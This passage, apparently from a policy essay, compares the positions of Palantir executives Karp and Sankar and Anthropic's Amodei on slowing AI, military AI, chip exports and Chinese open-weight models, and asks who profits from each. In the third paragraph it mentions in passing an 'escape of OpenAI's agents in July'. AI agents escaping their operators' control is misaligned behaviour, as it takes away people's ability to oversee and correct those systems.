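Sankar attacked the calls for a slowdown more directly than Karp did. Within days of Amodei's September essay, Sankar was dismissing fears of AI catastrophe as a Silicon Valley fantasy (Bolt, 2026, *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley’s Science-Fiction Fantasy*). On Fox News that month, he said that the push to slow AI rested on a "cult-like belief" and that "fear mongering" was the main obstacle to American workers using the technology well (*Shyam Sankar*, profile on CEOInterviews.AI).

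On CBS on 11 October, he went further and blamed the fear of AI on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, many of whose members worry about AI. He called it a "millenarian doomsday cult" with a messianic complex, and said that most of America's roughly 2,000 AI researchers shared its outlook. He said researcher Jacob Coxon's estimate of a 10 per cent chance of AI ending humanity was theological, not scientific. He also claimed that many AI researchers had taken up smoking to show how much they believed in AI, but Stan noted that he gave no names or evidence for this.

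Sankar has a point about the numbers, since there are no past cases from which to calculate a 10 per cent chance of extinction. People who work together can also easily talk each other into shared beliefs. But there are no past cases of countries losing an AI race either, so the same objection applies to Palantir's warnings. Calling people who worry about extinction a cult also doesn't explain away the escape of OpenAI's agents in July.

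Some of what Karp said on CBS was closer to Amodei's position. He said the technology industry had to prove AI's benefits to Americans, and that companies could not "abdicate" the job of designing safe products. A lab that asks for more time because it isn't sure its product is safe could say it is doing that job.

Sankar also defended the military's use of AI. He said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person could now do it in four hours. He denied that AI was choosing the targets. On his figures, assuming 40-hour weeks, planners used to spend about four hours on each strike, and one person would now spend about 14 seconds. Other officers may check the results, but at that pace a person can be involved and still have little time to judge. This is a reason to take Anthropic's worry about autonomous weapons seriously, even when a person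 formally approves each attack.

Sankar's case against slowing down differs from Karp's. Karp says only America's adversaries stand in the way of a complete pause. Sankar told Bloomberg that national security was only a means, and that the real aim was American prosperity. He compared turning away from AI to turning away from nuclear power in the 1970s. On that view, a pause would be a mistake even if America had no enemies. He also told Fox News Digital that the only threat to AI making America prosperous was "suicide, not homicide", and that the most pressing problems were power shortages and opposition to data centres. *Palantir CTO says the power grid is a bigger AI threat* (2026) contrasts this with the threat from Beijing.

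If Sankar is right that Americans are the bigger threat to their own success in AI, accusing the labs of paying too little attention to China is odd. In March he had sounded more like Karp. Semafor's *Palantir CTO says US has ‘lost deterrence’* (2026) quotes him asking why American companies had become "so disinterested in freedom and so exclusively invested in prosperity", and reports his view that working with the Pentagon was in the national interest.

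### Chinese models and American chips

Karp opposes a ban on open models, even though the best ones are Chinese. Others who think the labs take China too lightly might want to keep Chinese AI out of the United States. Karp argued in July that Europe had "regulated itself out of business", according to Fox Business.

His complaints about the labs suggest a further reason. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers keeps its data away from the labs and usually pays less. Axios reported that, among American companies, Coinbase had held down its costs with Chinese open-weight models, the start-up Cursor had built a product on one of Moonshot's, and Microsoft was considering DeepSeek.

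Sankar is harsher about Chinese models but no more eager to keep them out. He told Bloomberg that most of them were "stolen American IP", made by distilling the answers of American models, and that the labs should protect themselves better. But he was less worried about Chinese models than about America failing to profit from AI. He expected American open-weight models to offer an alternative, and praised Nvidia's.

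Opposing a ban is consistent with wanting America to win, at least in the race to adopt AI, because cheap models help American companies regardless of who made them. A broad ban would also affect open models from Nvidia and Amazon. But opposing a ban is harder to defend if winning means that the world depends on American AI, because each company that builds on a Chinese model helps make China's technology a standard. Such a model might also contain flaws that its users can't find. Karp could address some of these concerns by supporting a narrower rule, such as a ban on Chinese models in military systems.

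Chip sales are a better test, because compute is America's largest advantage. Karp does not seem to have taken a clear public position on selling chips to China. The nearest evidence is his POLITICO interview in November. In the headline of *Alex Karp's post-election damage control*, a very hostile account, Bellack (2026) credits him with "support for Jensen Huang", Nvidia's chief executive. Huang wants to sell chips to China and argues that this keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology. He also defends open models. Parekh writes that Huang and Amodei have been on opposite sides of both questions all year.

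It isn't clear from the headline which of Huang's views Karp supports. If he supports chip sales, he would be helping China overcome its greatest weakness, which is hard to reconcile with "either we win or China will win". He could defend that position only by adopting Sacks's idea that winning means selling American technology to everyone. If he supports Huang only on open models, there is no contradiction. On the public record, though, Amodei has taken the tougher line on China's access to chips.

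| | On stopping or slowing AI | On limits to military use | On chips for China | On open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karp | No pause while America has adversaries | Few, and set by law | No clear position | Against a ban |
| Sankar | Against a slowdown | Labs should work with the Pentagon | No clear position | Chinese ones are "stolen", but America needs its own |
| Amodei | For a slowdown, against a pause | No mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons | Against sales | Wants to stop Chinese labs distilling American models |

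### Who would profit

Palantir would gain from much of what Karp recommends. It gets about 41 per cent of its revenue from the US government, so more military spending on AI and looser limits on military use would both help it directly. Sankar is also a lieutenant colonel in the Army Reserve. When Fox News raised possible conflicts of interest, he said that lawyers managed his government work carefully to avoid them.

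Palantir relies on the labs' models, but it also competes with OpenAI and Anthropic to be the platform on which companies and governments use AI. Sankar says that customers' freedom to switch between models has driven Palantir's commercial growth. Cheap, interchangeable models are therefore good for Palantir, and open-weight ones are the cheapest. A single lab with a model that nobody could do without would threaten Palantir. Still, at the end of October Sankar said he didn't regret working with Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Palantir CTO says he doesn’t regret working with Anthropic*).

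Palantir would profit from a Chinese military threat whether or not the threat was real. Its commercial interest is therefore a reason to look for evidence that doesn't come from Karp, but it doesn't settle whether he is right. Epoch AI can measure the gap between American and Chinese models, and anyone can read Anthropic's policy papers, but outsiders can't check what unnamed chief executives told Karp in private.

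Karp's financial interest explains some of his views better than others. A pause in training new models would probably hurt Palantir less than the labs, because Palantir could keep connecting customers to existing models while its competitors spent heavily on research they couldn't use. His opposition to a pause is therefore less suspect than his opposition to limits on military AI or his support for open models.

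The labs' commercial interests deserve the same scrutiny. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was ahead of its commercial rivals and preparing to go public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A slowdown could protect its lead. Export controls would weaken the Chinese companies whose cheap models are taking business from American labs, and action against distillation would protect Anthropic's products from imitation.

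Some of Amodei's choices cost his company money, or risked doing so. Anthropic refused the Pentagon although it expected the resulting ban might cost it billions. Blocking models that become too capable for their safeguards would probably affect the leading labs first, and Anthropic is one of them. These choices are better evidence of his sincerity than his essays are, though he writes that responsible practices also help Anthropic recruit and sometimes win customers.

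American technology companies have more often exaggerated the rivalry than ignored it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War" the day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Scale AI sold data to AI developers and had contracts with the Pentagon. Less than two months later, Wang co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warns about sabotage. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen used the fear of Chinese domination to argue against safety regulation, and OpenAI used it to argue for weaker copyright limits.
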